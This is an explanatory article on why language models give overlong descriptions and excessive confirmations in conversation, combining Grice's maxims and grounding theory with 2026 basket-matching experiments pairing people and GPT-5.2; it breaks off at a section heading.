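# Why language models describe too much and confirm too often in conversation

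## How speakers decide how much to say and when to confirm

When two people talk about something that has no agreed name, they usually describe it at length once, check that they mean the same thing, and then refer to it in a few words. Large language models often fail to make this change. When researchers have had models discuss the same objects over several rounds, the models have tended to keep producing long descriptions, and in some experiments they have also asked for or given confirmation at nearly every turn. Judging whether this is excessive requires an account of how much a speaker has to say and how often partners have to check. Most of that account comes from two theories, a philosophical one that treats conversation as a cooperative activity and the psychological theory of grounding, which treats understanding as something partners have to establish together.

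Suppose two partners are matching pictures of baskets over text chat and have reached the same basket for the fourth time. A model describing it might write, "The next one is the rectangular wicker basket with two hinged lids, a curved handle across the middle and a checked cloth lining. Have you found it?" Two people might write "the picnic one" and "got it". Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this task with people and with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (LVLM stands for large vision-language model). One of their human pairs had settled on a short name for a basket by the third round, while pairs of models were still confirming heavily in the later rounds.

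Psychologists call a task of this kind a reference game. The director describes a target, and the matcher picks it out from several objects. The director's description of the target is called a referring expression. Over-description means giving more identifying detail than the partner needs at that point. Over-confirmation means asking for or giving evidence of understanding when the partner doesn't need it and the risk of error doesn't justify it.

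### Grice's maxims

The British philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose, even if it is a vague one. Participants therefore expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at that stage, given where it is going. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations under four headings, which have become known as the maxims of conversation:

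- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Under Grice's Maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, but no more informative than that. Grice himself called the second part disputable. He gave the example of two people mending a car: if one needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, "rather than two or six". A director gives too little information if the description fits three different baskets. Going through the lids, the handle and the lining for the fourth time gives too much, and probably also violates Grice's category of Manner, because the repetition makes the sentence longer without telling the matcher anything new.

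The analogy works because anyone can count the screws a job needs, but nobody can count the words needed to describe a basket in the same way. The maxims set a target for how much to say but give no method for finding it, and they imply that the speaker works it out alone before speaking.

### How partners establish that they understood

The central notion of grounding theory is common ground, which is what conversation partners know or assume together and know that they share. Grounding is the work they do to establish that the listener has understood. In most earlier models of conversation, a sentence became part of the common ground as soon as the speaker had uttered it. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that uttering a sentence is not enough, because the listener may have been distracted, misheard a word or thought of the wrong person.

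Their evidence came from a large corpus of British conversations, most of them casual. In one of these a man asks another how much time Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon". The first repeats the question, and the second says "oh" and then answers, "only Friday and Monday". On the usual view the first man asked his question when he uttered it. For Clark and Schaefer he had at that moment only presented it. A contribution to a conversation takes two phases:

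1. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider.
2. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough.

If the partner has not understood, the acceptance phase continues until the pair have dealt with the problem. The partner may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed but missed the words, or may have heard the words but not understood what the speaker meant. From "Pardon", the first man can tell that his partner missed the words, so he repeats the question instead of explaining it. The second man's answer about Friday and Monday then moves the conversation forward and shows that he took the question to be about days off. If he had named a sum of money, the first man would have known that something had gone wrong.

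Clark and Schaefer put five kinds of evidence of understanding in rough order from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, starting on the next relevant thing, acknowledging with a nod or an "uh huh", demonstrating what one has understood (by paraphrasing, for example), and repeating the speaker's words verbatim. How strong the evidence has to be depends on the grounding criterion, which is how sure the partners need to be that they understood each other before they move on. They aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes, never perfectly, so the criterion varies with the purpose. In an example from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a speaker explains where he lives, and the listener sets the criterion high if she plans to drive there but low if the two are only making small talk at a party. *Grounding in Communication*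 (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reports that callers to British directory enquiries, who wanted a telephone number exactly right, repeated it back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

If every utterance needs accepting, then an "uh huh" needs accepting too, and so does that acceptance, without end. Clark and Schaefer answered that each piece of evidence needs only weaker evidence to accept it, so the chain reaches the weakest kinds of evidence and stops, rarely after more than two or three steps. In one example from their corpus, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two"; the other repeats it; the first says "yes"; the second says thanks and moves on. Traum, who studies dialogue between people and computers, doubted that every acceptance needs accepting, and suggested that an utterance that only responds to an earlier one may need no acknowledgement. On either account, it would be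 odd for one "confirmed" to keep prompting another.

### Sharing the effort

Clark and Brennan rejected the old idea that speakers look for the shortest expression that will let the listener understand on the first attempt. They read Grice's maxims of Quantity and Manner as a version of this idea, and gave three reasons why it fails as a description of what people do. Speakers are short of time, so they start before they have the right phrase. They make errors and have to correct them. And they often do not know enough about the listener to tell which phrase would work, even with unlimited time to think.

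They replaced it with the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had proposed five years earlier. According to this principle, partners try to keep down their combined work, from the first attempt at a contribution until both have accepted it. A speaker can therefore reasonably do things that would be mistakes for someone working alone. A director may knowingly offer a doubtful phrase with a rising intonation, as in "the person ice skating that has two arms?", because a quick yes or no from the matcher takes less work than a perfect description. A confused matcher does better to ask "kind of standing up?" than "what?", because the director can tell from the narrower question what to add.

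Speakers also break difficult material into pieces and wait for a sign of understanding after each one. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, a woman giving out an address over the telephone split it into six parts (the name of the bank, the street number, the street and so on), and the caller said "yes" or something like it after each. When the caller missed the street number, the woman repeated only that. Such frequent confirmation was appropriate because the caller needed the address word for word. The more difficult the partners expect something to be, the smaller the pieces they use. In ordinary talk the pieces are larger. Speakers in the same corpus changed turns after a median of 13 words, and in long turns the listener put in an acknowledgement after a median of nine.

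The effort of speaking and confirming depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan listed eleven costs. The speaker bears those of formulating and producing an utterance, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and the two share the rest, including those of changing speakers, making errors and repairing them. Face to face, nodding in the middle of someone's sentence takes almost no effort. In a typed chat, an "okay" is hard to time precisely and may interrupt the other person. Typing is slower than talking, and reading is generally harder than listening, though complicated instructions may be easier to read than to hear. People who type fast are willing to use more words.

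Clark and Brennan tested the idea using an experiment by Philip Cohen, in which tutors instructed students in assembling a pump, either by telephone or by keyboard. On the telephone, the tutors first got the student to identify a part, waited for a "yep", and only then explained what to do with it. On the keyboard, they put the identification and the instruction into a single turn, so their messages were fuller and they made fewer separate checks. Because people also type to chatbots, the medium can justify some of the length of a model's messages. But it makes confirmation at every turn harder to justify, because taking a turn takes more effort in typing than in speech.

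### The tangram experiment

The best-known measurements of how people cut down both description and checking come from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, and most later work with baskets and models copies their design. They seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards showing tangram figures, black silhouettes made by rearranging the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. The director's cards lay in a target order and the matcher's in a random one, and the director had to get the matcher to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the cards shuffled between trials. The six trials took about 25 minutes. Eight pairs made 576 placements in total and got only 2% wrong.

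Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The steepest drop came between the first and second trials. One director first described a figure as a person who was ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial the director called it a person ice skating with two arms, on the fourth "the ice skater" with a few other words, and on the sixth just "the ice skater."

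Checking decreased at the same rate. In the simplest pattern, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs called the basic exchange, the director named the figure, the matcher said "okay", and they moved on to the next.

| Percentage of figure placements in which | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pair needed only a basic exchange | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
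| the matcher asked for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| the matcher offered a detail and asked for confirmation | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| the director followed up after an acceptance | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The last row covers moves such as "You've got that one, right?" after the matcher has already said "okay", which is close to the question the model asks in the basket example. Directors made these moves after about a third of placements while the figures were new, but had almost stopped by the fifth trial. Matchers kept saying "okay" to the end, so partners still confirmed, but they got it down to a word or two and directors rarely asked for it. They did this even though the task called for accuracy, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs presumed that both partners had set their criterion high.

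Elimination can shorten descriptions within a trial. As the matcher places cards, fewer remain, and the twelfth hardly needs describing. On the first trial, the directors' word count fell by 4.6 with each position in the sequence. But elimination cannot explain the drop from one trial to the next, since every trial began again with all twelve figures. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also pointed out that the fall within a trial had shrunk to 0.4 words per position by the sixth trial, as expected if partners were by then relying on agreed names instead of elimination. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a director who uses only eight words for a figure has few left to cut.

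Speakers seem to shorten their descriptions of the figures because their partner has accepted earlier ones, rather than because of practice. Krauss and Weinheimer, who devised the original version of the task, found in 1964 that speakers shortened their repeated references only if their listeners could talk back. People who repeatedly describe the same things to a tape recorder also get practice, but they shorten their descriptions less.

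Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates are a small sample for general claims about conversation, but Zeng and colleagues found the same trend when they moved the task online. Their human pairs typed instead of talking and described baskets instead of tangrams, and they also used fewer words and turns with each round.

### Conceptual pacts

*Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (Brennan and Clark, 1996) describes what partners gain over the course of a conversation. People vary widely in what they call things. In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, speakers in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same terms for the same common object. Within a single conversation, most of this variation disappears because partners take up each other's words, a habit known as lexical entrainment. Brennan and Clark explained it as the result of a conceptual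 pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to think of an object. Two pairs in the tangram experiment formed different but valid pacts about the same figure, which one pair called "the ice skater" and the other called a ballerina.

A pact saves effort because the partners don't have to make the same decision again. But they can reuse words without using fewer of them. A speaker who repeated the same forty words every round would be consistent but would save nobody any time. People usually do both, reusing their words while dropping the details they no longer need.

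Pacts also do not entirely fit the Maxim of Quantity. Partners who had said "collie" because there were two dogs among the pictures often kept saying "collie" later, when "dog" would have been enough. If the only goal is to identify the picture, "collie" then gives too much information. Later researchers have questioned how strong the evidence for this persistence is, and how far speakers keep to a pact with a new partner. Still, people sometimes keep a more specific word because it is the one they agreed on, which is a reason not to treat the shortest adequate expression as the human standard.

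### What fixes the amount required

In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes how, in 1968, Douglas Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a department store several blocks away. When he asked in the local accent, people gave him short directions. When he used a rural Missouri accent, the directions were significantly longer and more detailed, about the same as when he said he was from out of town. He hadn't asked for the extra detail. The pedestrians had guessed how much knowledge of the city he shared with them and filled in the rest.

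Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) showed the same dependence when speakers could rely on a shared history instead of a guess. Directors first worked out their references with one partner and then repeated the task with a new one. They kept their short references if the new partner had sat in on the earlier conversation as a silent participant, but not if the new partner had only overheard it. The directors relied on the earlier wording only with someone they could count as a party to the agreement.

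This supplies what was missing from Grice's account. The second half of his Maxim of Quantity is to say no more than is required, but it doesn't specify how much that is. The answer depends on the partners' common ground and how sure they need to be. Common ground makes "the picnic one" possible, but it doesn't explain why a speaker should prefer it. The speaker could describe the lids and the handle again, and the matcher would still find the right basket. Explaining why the longer description is too much takes something like Grice's maxim, or the wish to spare both partners effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs drew on both ideas. They took from Grice the preference for a phrase no wordier than necessary, then set out to show how two people find out what is necessary.

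Nobody can therefore recognise over-description or over-confirmation from a single message. On the first trial, forty-one words about a tangram figure were about right, and an extra check by the director was right a third of the time. On the sixth trial with the same partner, "the ice skater" and an "okay" would be enough. If a stranger replaced the matcher at that point, they would need most of the original forty-one words.

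## The basket-matching experiment with people and GPT-5.2

Zeng and colleagues kept most of the tangram design and assigned GPT-5.2 the role of director, matcher, both or neither. They presented the results in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. One of them, Susan Brennan, also worked with Clark on grounding and conceptual pacts.

### The task and the players

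Each pair played four rounds with the same twelve baskets, which have no obvious names. The director saw the baskets in a fixed order and described them one at a time by text chat. The matcher had the same pictures in a pool and moved them into twelve slots. Both could write as much as they liked, ask questions and correct mistakes until the matcher submitted the sequence. Both players then saw how they had done and started the next round in the same roles, with the baskets in a new order.

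The matcher's pool also included baskets that the director never described, so that the matcher could not identify the last few targets by elimination, as was possible in the tangram experiment. The paper's text gives the number of extra baskets as four, but its appendix shows six. Six is probably right, because the instructions to the model matcher number the candidates from 1 to 18.

The researchers recruited 103 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All were fluent English speakers in the United States. They knew that their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which. The final collection has 89 pairs and 356 dialogues:

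- 32 pairs of two people
- 22 pairs with a human director and GPT-5.2 as matcher
- 17 pairs with GPT-5.2 as director and a human matcher
- 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 with another copy of itself

Zeng and colleagues excluded human sessions with signs of cheating or of ignoring the instructions. They offered 53 places to human pairs and ended up with 32 usable sessions. The human results therefore show what attentive people can do on this task, and two random strangers on the internet would probably do worse.

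GPT-5.2 was the newest frontier model when the experiment began. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had been unable to handle four rounds of twelve objects. The researchers set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none" so that it would answer quickly. It had access to everything both partners had written in earlier rounds. They instructed it to write concise messages but also, as director, to encourage confirmation, which makes it harder to claim that the model over-confirms without being prompted to.

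### The measures

Accuracy is the percentage of the twelve baskets placed in the right slot, so each basket counts for 8.3 percentage points. The researchers measured effort by counting the words and turns that both partners used in a round. They also measured the length of the director's referring expressions in content words, which exclude words like "the" and "with". The published lengths must be totals for all twelve baskets, because twelve descriptions of 446 words each would not fit in a round of 1,355 words.

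GPT-5, another OpenAI model, extracted the referring expressions from the transcripts. The researchers checked this procedure against 800 descriptions that people had extracted by hand, and the two sets agreed well (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1). But all those descriptions came from human pairs, so the check didn't test how well the procedure works on a model's much longer messages.

The last measure is lexical overlap, the share of a description's content words that the director had already used for the same basket in the previous round. If T(i) stands for the content words of the description in round i, counting repeated words separately, then

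overlap in round i = |T(i−1) ∩ T(i)| ÷ |T(i)|

Suppose a director's first description is "the rectangular wicker picnic basket with two hinged lids", which has seven content words. The table shows four things the director might write in the second round.

| Description in round 2 | Content words | Already used in round 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the picnic basket" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| the whole first description again | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
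| the whole first description plus "like a small suitcase" | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| "the lunch one" | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two descriptions get the same perfect score, but only the first saves effort. A director who pasted in the same caption every round without reading the matcher's replies would also score 1.00. The measure compares directors' descriptions with their own earlier wording, so it doesn't show whether they took up their partner's words. A pair who came up with a new and much better name would score zero for that round. Zeng and colleagues therefore count overlap as entrainment only when the descriptions also get shorter.

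### Two people, and two copies of the model

Human pairs placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the fourth. They used about 450 words in the first round, roughly a third as many as the model pairs, and about 75 fewer with each round after that. Their descriptions also got shorter, and more than half of the content words in each description came from the previous round.

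One pair finished all four rounds in 28 minutes with only two errors, both in the first round. By the third round they were calling one basket the "scary rodent", a name that included a word from the matcher. Another pair had trouble telling two similar baskets apart, and the director later referred to one of them as "the one we worked hard on last time". That phrase mentions no feature of the basket, so the matcher could understand it only from having been there.

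The model pairs started out more accurate than the people but got worse, and they hardly changed how much they wrote.

| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Words by both partners | 1,355 | 1,403 | 1,422 | 1,384 |
| Content words in descriptions | 446 | 437 | 420 | 446 |
| Lexical overlap | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

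That comes to about 115 words per basket in every round, including about 37 content words in the director's description. The models' overlap was high because the director kept giving much the same long description, so judging by overlap alone would make them look at least as good at entrainment as the people.

In the transcripts, human matchers nearly always accepted a description with "done", "ok" or "got it". Model matchers tended to repeat it in full, as in "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", followed by where the handles were and which slot the basket had gone into. This is close to verbatim repetition, which is the strongest evidence of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's scale, and the models gave it even for baskets they had already matched several times. In some sessions, every turn ended with a request for confirmation.

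Directors also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. In one session printed by Zeng and colleagues, the director began with "a rectangular picnic-style wicker basket with a hinged lid", then described which way the lid opened and the tall handle in the middle. The matcher found the basket. Three rounds later, the director described the lid and handle again and added that the basket was "More like a little suitcase than a tote". The matcher repeated most of this, including the suitcase comparison, and asked whether it had the right basket. The director confirmed by describing the lid and handle once more.

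In the third round of the same session, the picnic basket was the target, but the director described a dark oval basket with a pale band near the base. The matcher repeated that description but still correctly put the picnic basket in the slot. Zeng and colleagues call this inexplicable.

The paper is more definite about one cause of the falling accuracy. In later rounds, the model director occasionally began describing the baskets in the wrong order. If the seventh basket is a hamper and the director describes a bucket, the matcher can understand the description perfectly, put the bucket in the seventh slot and still get it wrong. A longer description or a question about the bucket's handle would not have helped. The drop from 92.2% to 76.6% is therefore weaker evidence about grounding than it first appears, because some of it comes from these ordering errors. The long descriptions and constant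 confirmations are better evidence, because they also appeared when the director was describing the right basket.

### People paired with the model

To compare the four pairings, the researchers fitted a straight line to each measure over the four rounds. The slope gives the average change per round. An asterisk marks slopes unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

| Average change per round | Two people | Two models | Human director, model matcher | Model director, human matcher |
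|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +4.0* | −5.3* | −1.1 | −15.3* |
| Words by both partners | −74.9* | +10.6 | −129.1 | −24.7 |
| Turns | −4.1* | −0.3 | −5.7* | +0.2 |
| Content words in descriptions | −36.6* | −1.8 | −32.0* | −37.3* |
| Lexical overlap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1* |

Pairs with a human director and a model matcher had the lowest accuracy in the first round and did not reliably improve. They also used the most words and turns in every round. Their word count appears to fall faster than that of human pairs, but it varied so much between pairs that the decline could be due to chance. The human directors used only about 100 more content words per round than with a human matcher, and they shortened their descriptions at nearly the same rate, so most of the extra talk must have come from the matcher's messages and the director's replies to them.

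In one of these dialogues, the director described a rabbit-shaped basket as "the other rabbit basket looking into the camera", and the model placed it and asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the second round the director specified the red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again. By the third round the director was mentioning the feet unprompted, and the model stopped asking but still repeated the description. In the fourth round the director left out the red eyes, but the model included them in its reply. Zeng and colleagues argue that the basket was distinctive enough to make all this checking a violation of the Maxim of Quantity. That seems fair for the second round, but in the first the director's phrase implies that there was another rabbit, so one question to rule it out was reasonable.

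The pairs with a model director and a human matcher did worst. They began at 85% accuracy and lost about 15 points a round, which would put them at around 40% by the fourth. They also used about twice as many words as the human pairs. The model does not seem to have adapted to its partner, even though its descriptions got shorter as fast as those in the human pairs. According to the overlap figures, in the third and fourth rounds it used more and more new words for baskets it had already described, so the matcher had fewer familiar words to go by.

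Nearly all of that shortening came in the second round, and some of it may have occurred because matchers asked fewer questions. The procedure for extracting descriptions collects every descriptive phrase about a basket, including those in answers to the matcher's questions. If the matcher stops asking questions, the director's descriptions will look shorter even if the opening message is just as long. Zeng and colleagues found that some people who started out asking questions appeared to decide that their partner was not a capable communicator, and gave up.

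The paper's example is a bucket-shaped basket with a dark handle, which closely resembled another in the set. In the first round, the matcher pointed out that two baskets fitted the description, and the director explained which had the narrower band below the rim. In the second round, the matcher had to ask about the band again, then about its position, light rings on the body and a zigzag pattern. The pair got the basket right both times. In the third round, the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, and the matcher, who couldn't have known it was the wrong one, typed "done". In the fourth, the director described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the director replied that the basket was correct for the current slot, and the pair made another error.

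After the last round, participants rated their partners from 1 to 5 on capability, helpfulness, understanding, adaptability and whether the collaboration had improved. People with human partners gave average ratings between 4.25 and 4.88. People with GPT-5.2 gave averages between 2.12 and 3.18, and only one of the ten was above 3. The lowest, 2.12, came from human matchers rating whether their collaboration with the model director had improved. On the same question, the averages from people with human partners were 4.47 and 4.88.

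The participants also had little difficulty telling whether their partner was a person or an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), they rated human partners at about 77 and GPT-5.2 at about 13, although it had instructions never to say that it was an AI. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its failure to build common ground may be part of what gave it away. The survey can't confirm this, because a partner who types a flawless forty-word description of a basket within seconds would also arouse suspicion in the first round, before there is any common ground to use.

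### More reasoning and mixed pairs of models

The main experiment used one model with one set of instructions and no extended reasoning, so Zeng and colleagues ran a few more sessions between models. In one variant they removed the requirement to reason before each message and most of the advice on how to communicate. In others they raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, or paired it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025. They ran each variant at most twice. In the rows with two different models, the first is presumably the director, as in the paper's names for its main pairings.

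| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (18 pairs) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Simplified instructions | 100.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| High reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
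| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Accuracy in the reasoning settings did not rise steadily from round to round, and Zeng and colleagues conclude from this that more reasoning did not help the models build common ground. The results are too weak to support that conclusion, because a pair that starts with eleven or twelve baskets right has almost no room to improve, and most of the changes between rounds amount to a single basket. The clearer difference is in the fourth round, which all three reasoning settings ended above 90%, against 76.6% without reasoning. With so few sessions this could be luck, but it fits the idea that much of the decline came from losing track of the pictures, which a model might avoid by checking its work.

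The conversations stayed long with reasoning turned on. The pair used between 1,134 and 1,232 words a round at the low setting, and between 1,724 and 1,981 at the high setting, more than in the main experiment. The high setting looked a little more human in one respect, because the director's descriptions fell from 663 content words in the first round to 327 in the fourth, with an overlap of 0.7. But the first round was unusually long, the director still used about 27 content words per basket in the fourth, and the total word count barely changed.

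The mixed pairs of models mostly did badly. Both pairings of GPT-5.2 with Gemini ended at 50%. When Claude was the first of the pair, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.5%, the only clear improvement in the table. This pair also wrote the most, with 2,688 words in the first round and 2,112 in the fourth, so writing more did not lead to better understanding here. It is less clear why two different models did so much worse than two copies of one. Copies of the same model may describe and recognise baskets in the same way, so they can match well without having to work anything out together. That would also explain why pairs of GPT-5.2 began at 92.2% while people, who had to find shared words from scratch, began at about 80%.

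### Results on later models

In June 2026, some members of the same group repeated the task with GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5 (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). They ran 40 sessions of five rounds each, all between two copies of the same model. In some sessions they used instructions in the style of the original experiment, and in others they told the models to keep their messages very short.

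They also corrected the software, which had put the picture of the current round's baskets near the beginning of the model's input, before the conversation so far. They moved the picture to the end, just before the model's next message, and clearly labelled it with the round number. They also fixed a line in the original instructions which said that feedback from previous rounds showed different baskets, when the baskets had been the same all along.

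After these changes, accuracy stayed high with both models and both kinds of instructions. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered. But the steady fall in accuracy now looks more like a product of the original setup than a general fact about models in conversation. With instructions in the original style, GPT-5.2 was still wordy, averaging 1,251 words a round compared with about 1,391 in the first experiment, and the count fell only modestly from round to round.

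GPT-5.5 averaged 710 words under the same instructions, a little over half as many as GPT-5.2. OpenAI describes the newer model's default style as more concise and direct, which may fully explain the difference. Being brief from the first message is different from becoming briefer as shared knowledge with a partner grows. GPT-5.5's word count also fell only modestly over the rounds, and its average was about one and a half times what the human pairs in the first experiment used in their opening round.

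## Five explanations and what each predicts

In the fourth round, GPT-5.2 still described the picnic basket in full, even though its input included a transcript of the first three rounds. There are five main explanations for this. In three, the model lacks something, either by itself or in relation to its partner. In the other two, the behaviour is either a sensible precaution or a product of the experiment.

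### Models do not represent common ground

Zeng and colleagues attribute both the long descriptions and the constant checking to an inability to model common ground. To shorten a description safely, a director has to know which words this matcher has accepted for this basket, and that the matcher will remember them. To stop checking, the director has to know that the pair are already sure enough. A director who doesn't track this in effect treats the matcher as a stranger in every round, and with a stranger it makes sense to give a full description and ask for confirmation.

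The transcript may show that the matcher typed "got it" after "the picnic one", but the director still has to conclude from this that three words are now enough. According to Zeng and colleagues, training data reflect the conventional meanings of words rather than the pacts that partners form in conversation. They also point to a 1995 discussion by Brennan and Eric Hulteen of how a spoken-language system could model the grounding criterion and so avoid routinely confirming everything.

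*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a matcher for reference games that stores the current common ground in explicit sets. A chatbot has no component built for this. If it represents common ground at all, it does so in the network's activity as it processes the transcript, where an observer cannot simply look it up.

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) take a stronger position in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*. Their CONTEXT-ALIGN framework lists eleven things an AI system would have to do to converse as people do. One is managing common ground, which means recognising how each contribution changes what the partners take for granted, and keeping the common ground of separate conversations apart. Another is accepting repairs and clarifications without making the partner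 restate earlier information.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick suspect that the architecture of current models makes it hard to keep track of what the partners in a conversation have established. A language model handles a conversation as one long string of tokens (words and pieces of words), which they think contains no structured model of who has agreed to what. If a system retains too little of the string, it loses what the partners have established, but if it retains too much, it may mix up separate matters. For example, a customer who reports a software bug and later asks about a bill might get troubleshooting advice about the bill. Summaries lose detail, and a larger memory doesn't identify which parts matter. Sterken and Kirkpatrick are inclined to think these limits are insurmountable in principle, "though they might not be".

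This kind of forgetting cannot explain the trouble with the baskets, because four rounds between two copies of GPT-5.2 came to about 5,600 words, which a current model can easily take in at once. The point about the single string is also weaker than it looks, since a person who reads a transcript receives a single string too and can usually tell what the speakers have agreed on. Understanding depends on what the reader or the network builds from that string. One proposed remedy is more checking, with questions such as "Just to confirm, you want examples relevant to Southeast Asia?", but a model that can't judge when such a question is needed would ask it too often.

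### Words cost models nothing

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, take a more hopeful view of the training data. Models learn from large amounts of human language, in which people routinely shorten their references, and the input usually includes the history of the current conversation. The best model they tested could also follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions about as well as people do, though it did not shorten its own. Hua and Artzi conclude that current training does not teach models to do this. One explanation is that models can adapt but have no reason to, because they don't spend time and effort on each word as people do. Training may even have rewarded length. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, cite earlier findings that training on human feedback makes responses longer.

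Vaduguru and colleagues treat speakers as choosing the most useful message. A message is useful if the listener picks the right object, and its cost is its number of words. The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract one from the other:

U(m) = P(m) − c × n(m)

Here P(m) is the probability that the listener picks the right object after message m, n(m) is the number of words in the message, and c is the penalty per word. Suppose a director can describe the picnic basket in three ways, and the penalty per word equals half a percentage point of success (c = 0.005). The chances of success in this table are invented.

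| Message | Words | Chance of success, round 1 | Utility, round 1 | Chance of success, round 4 | Utility, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the picnic one" | 3 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.97 | **0.955** |
| "the picnic basket with two lids" | 6 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.98 | 0.950 |
| "the rectangular wicker basket with two hinged lids, a curved handle across the middle and a checked cloth lining" | 19 | 0.95 | **0.855** | 0.99 | 0.895 |

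With this penalty per word, the best message has 19 words in the first round and three in the fourth, which is roughly what people do. Without a penalty, the utility is just the chance of success, and the 19-word description is best in both rounds. In the fourth round it is only two percentage points more likely to succeed than "the picnic one", but the director has no reason to choose the shorter message, even though it knows exactly how much the matcher has learned.

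Any penalty from about a third of a percentage point to a little over one point per word produces the same switch from long to short descriptions. Above about seven points, the director opens with "the picnic one" in the first round, when that description fails four times in ten.

The same table shows the point of disagreement with Zeng and colleagues. A director who has not registered what happened in the earlier rounds keeps using the first-round chances, and so sends all 19 words in the fourth round even with a penalty of half a point per word. A penalty on words would therefore not be enough.

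In their own training, Vaduguru and colleagues use preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred message is the shortest one that worked. They chose this method to avoid combining success and message length in one score, because there are many ways to do that and some are hard to optimise.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, agree that descriptions plausibly stay long because extra words take a model no effort. But they argue that a speaker who draws on a history shared with a partner should come to share more wording with that partner than with a stranger, however long the descriptions are. If this doesn't happen, the lack of effort cannot be the full explanation.

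The explanation also accounts for excessive description better than for needless confirmation questions. To explain those questions, we must also assume that taking another turn requires no effort from the model either. That is plausible, but Hua and Artzi, and Vaduguru and colleagues, could not show it because the listener in their games picks an object and cannot reply.

### People and models see and name things differently

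Before two partners can settle on "the ice skater", both must be able to see a skater in the silhouette. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, call this a shared interpretative stance, meaning compatible ways of perceiving and categorising things that let each partner build on the other's descriptions. Remembering and repeating a partner's words is not enough if those words describe features the other would never have noticed.

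People tend to describe tangrams by analogy, as dancers or skaters, while GPT-5, the model Jones and colleagues used, leaned towards geometry. A person who hears about a diamond above two small triangles may well find the right figure, but has no name to use for it next time. Two copies of a model share their architecture, training data and instructions, so they start with much the same habits. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form a pact belongs to the pair rather than to either partner alone.

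Some theorists think pacts require partners to track each other's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. According to earlier work that Jones and colleagues cite, people do this better than models. If this skill matters most, a person paired with a model should do better than two models, because at least one partner has it. If shared ways of seeing matter more, the two models should do better.

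This explanation accounts for misunderstandings better than for long descriptions. Two copies of a model should be in the best position to agree on a short name, yet the pairs of GPT-5.2 kept using long descriptions. Jones and colleagues don't apply their account to length. Instead, they point to the effort of producing words and argue that models have no natural pressure to be concise.

### Extra words are insurance

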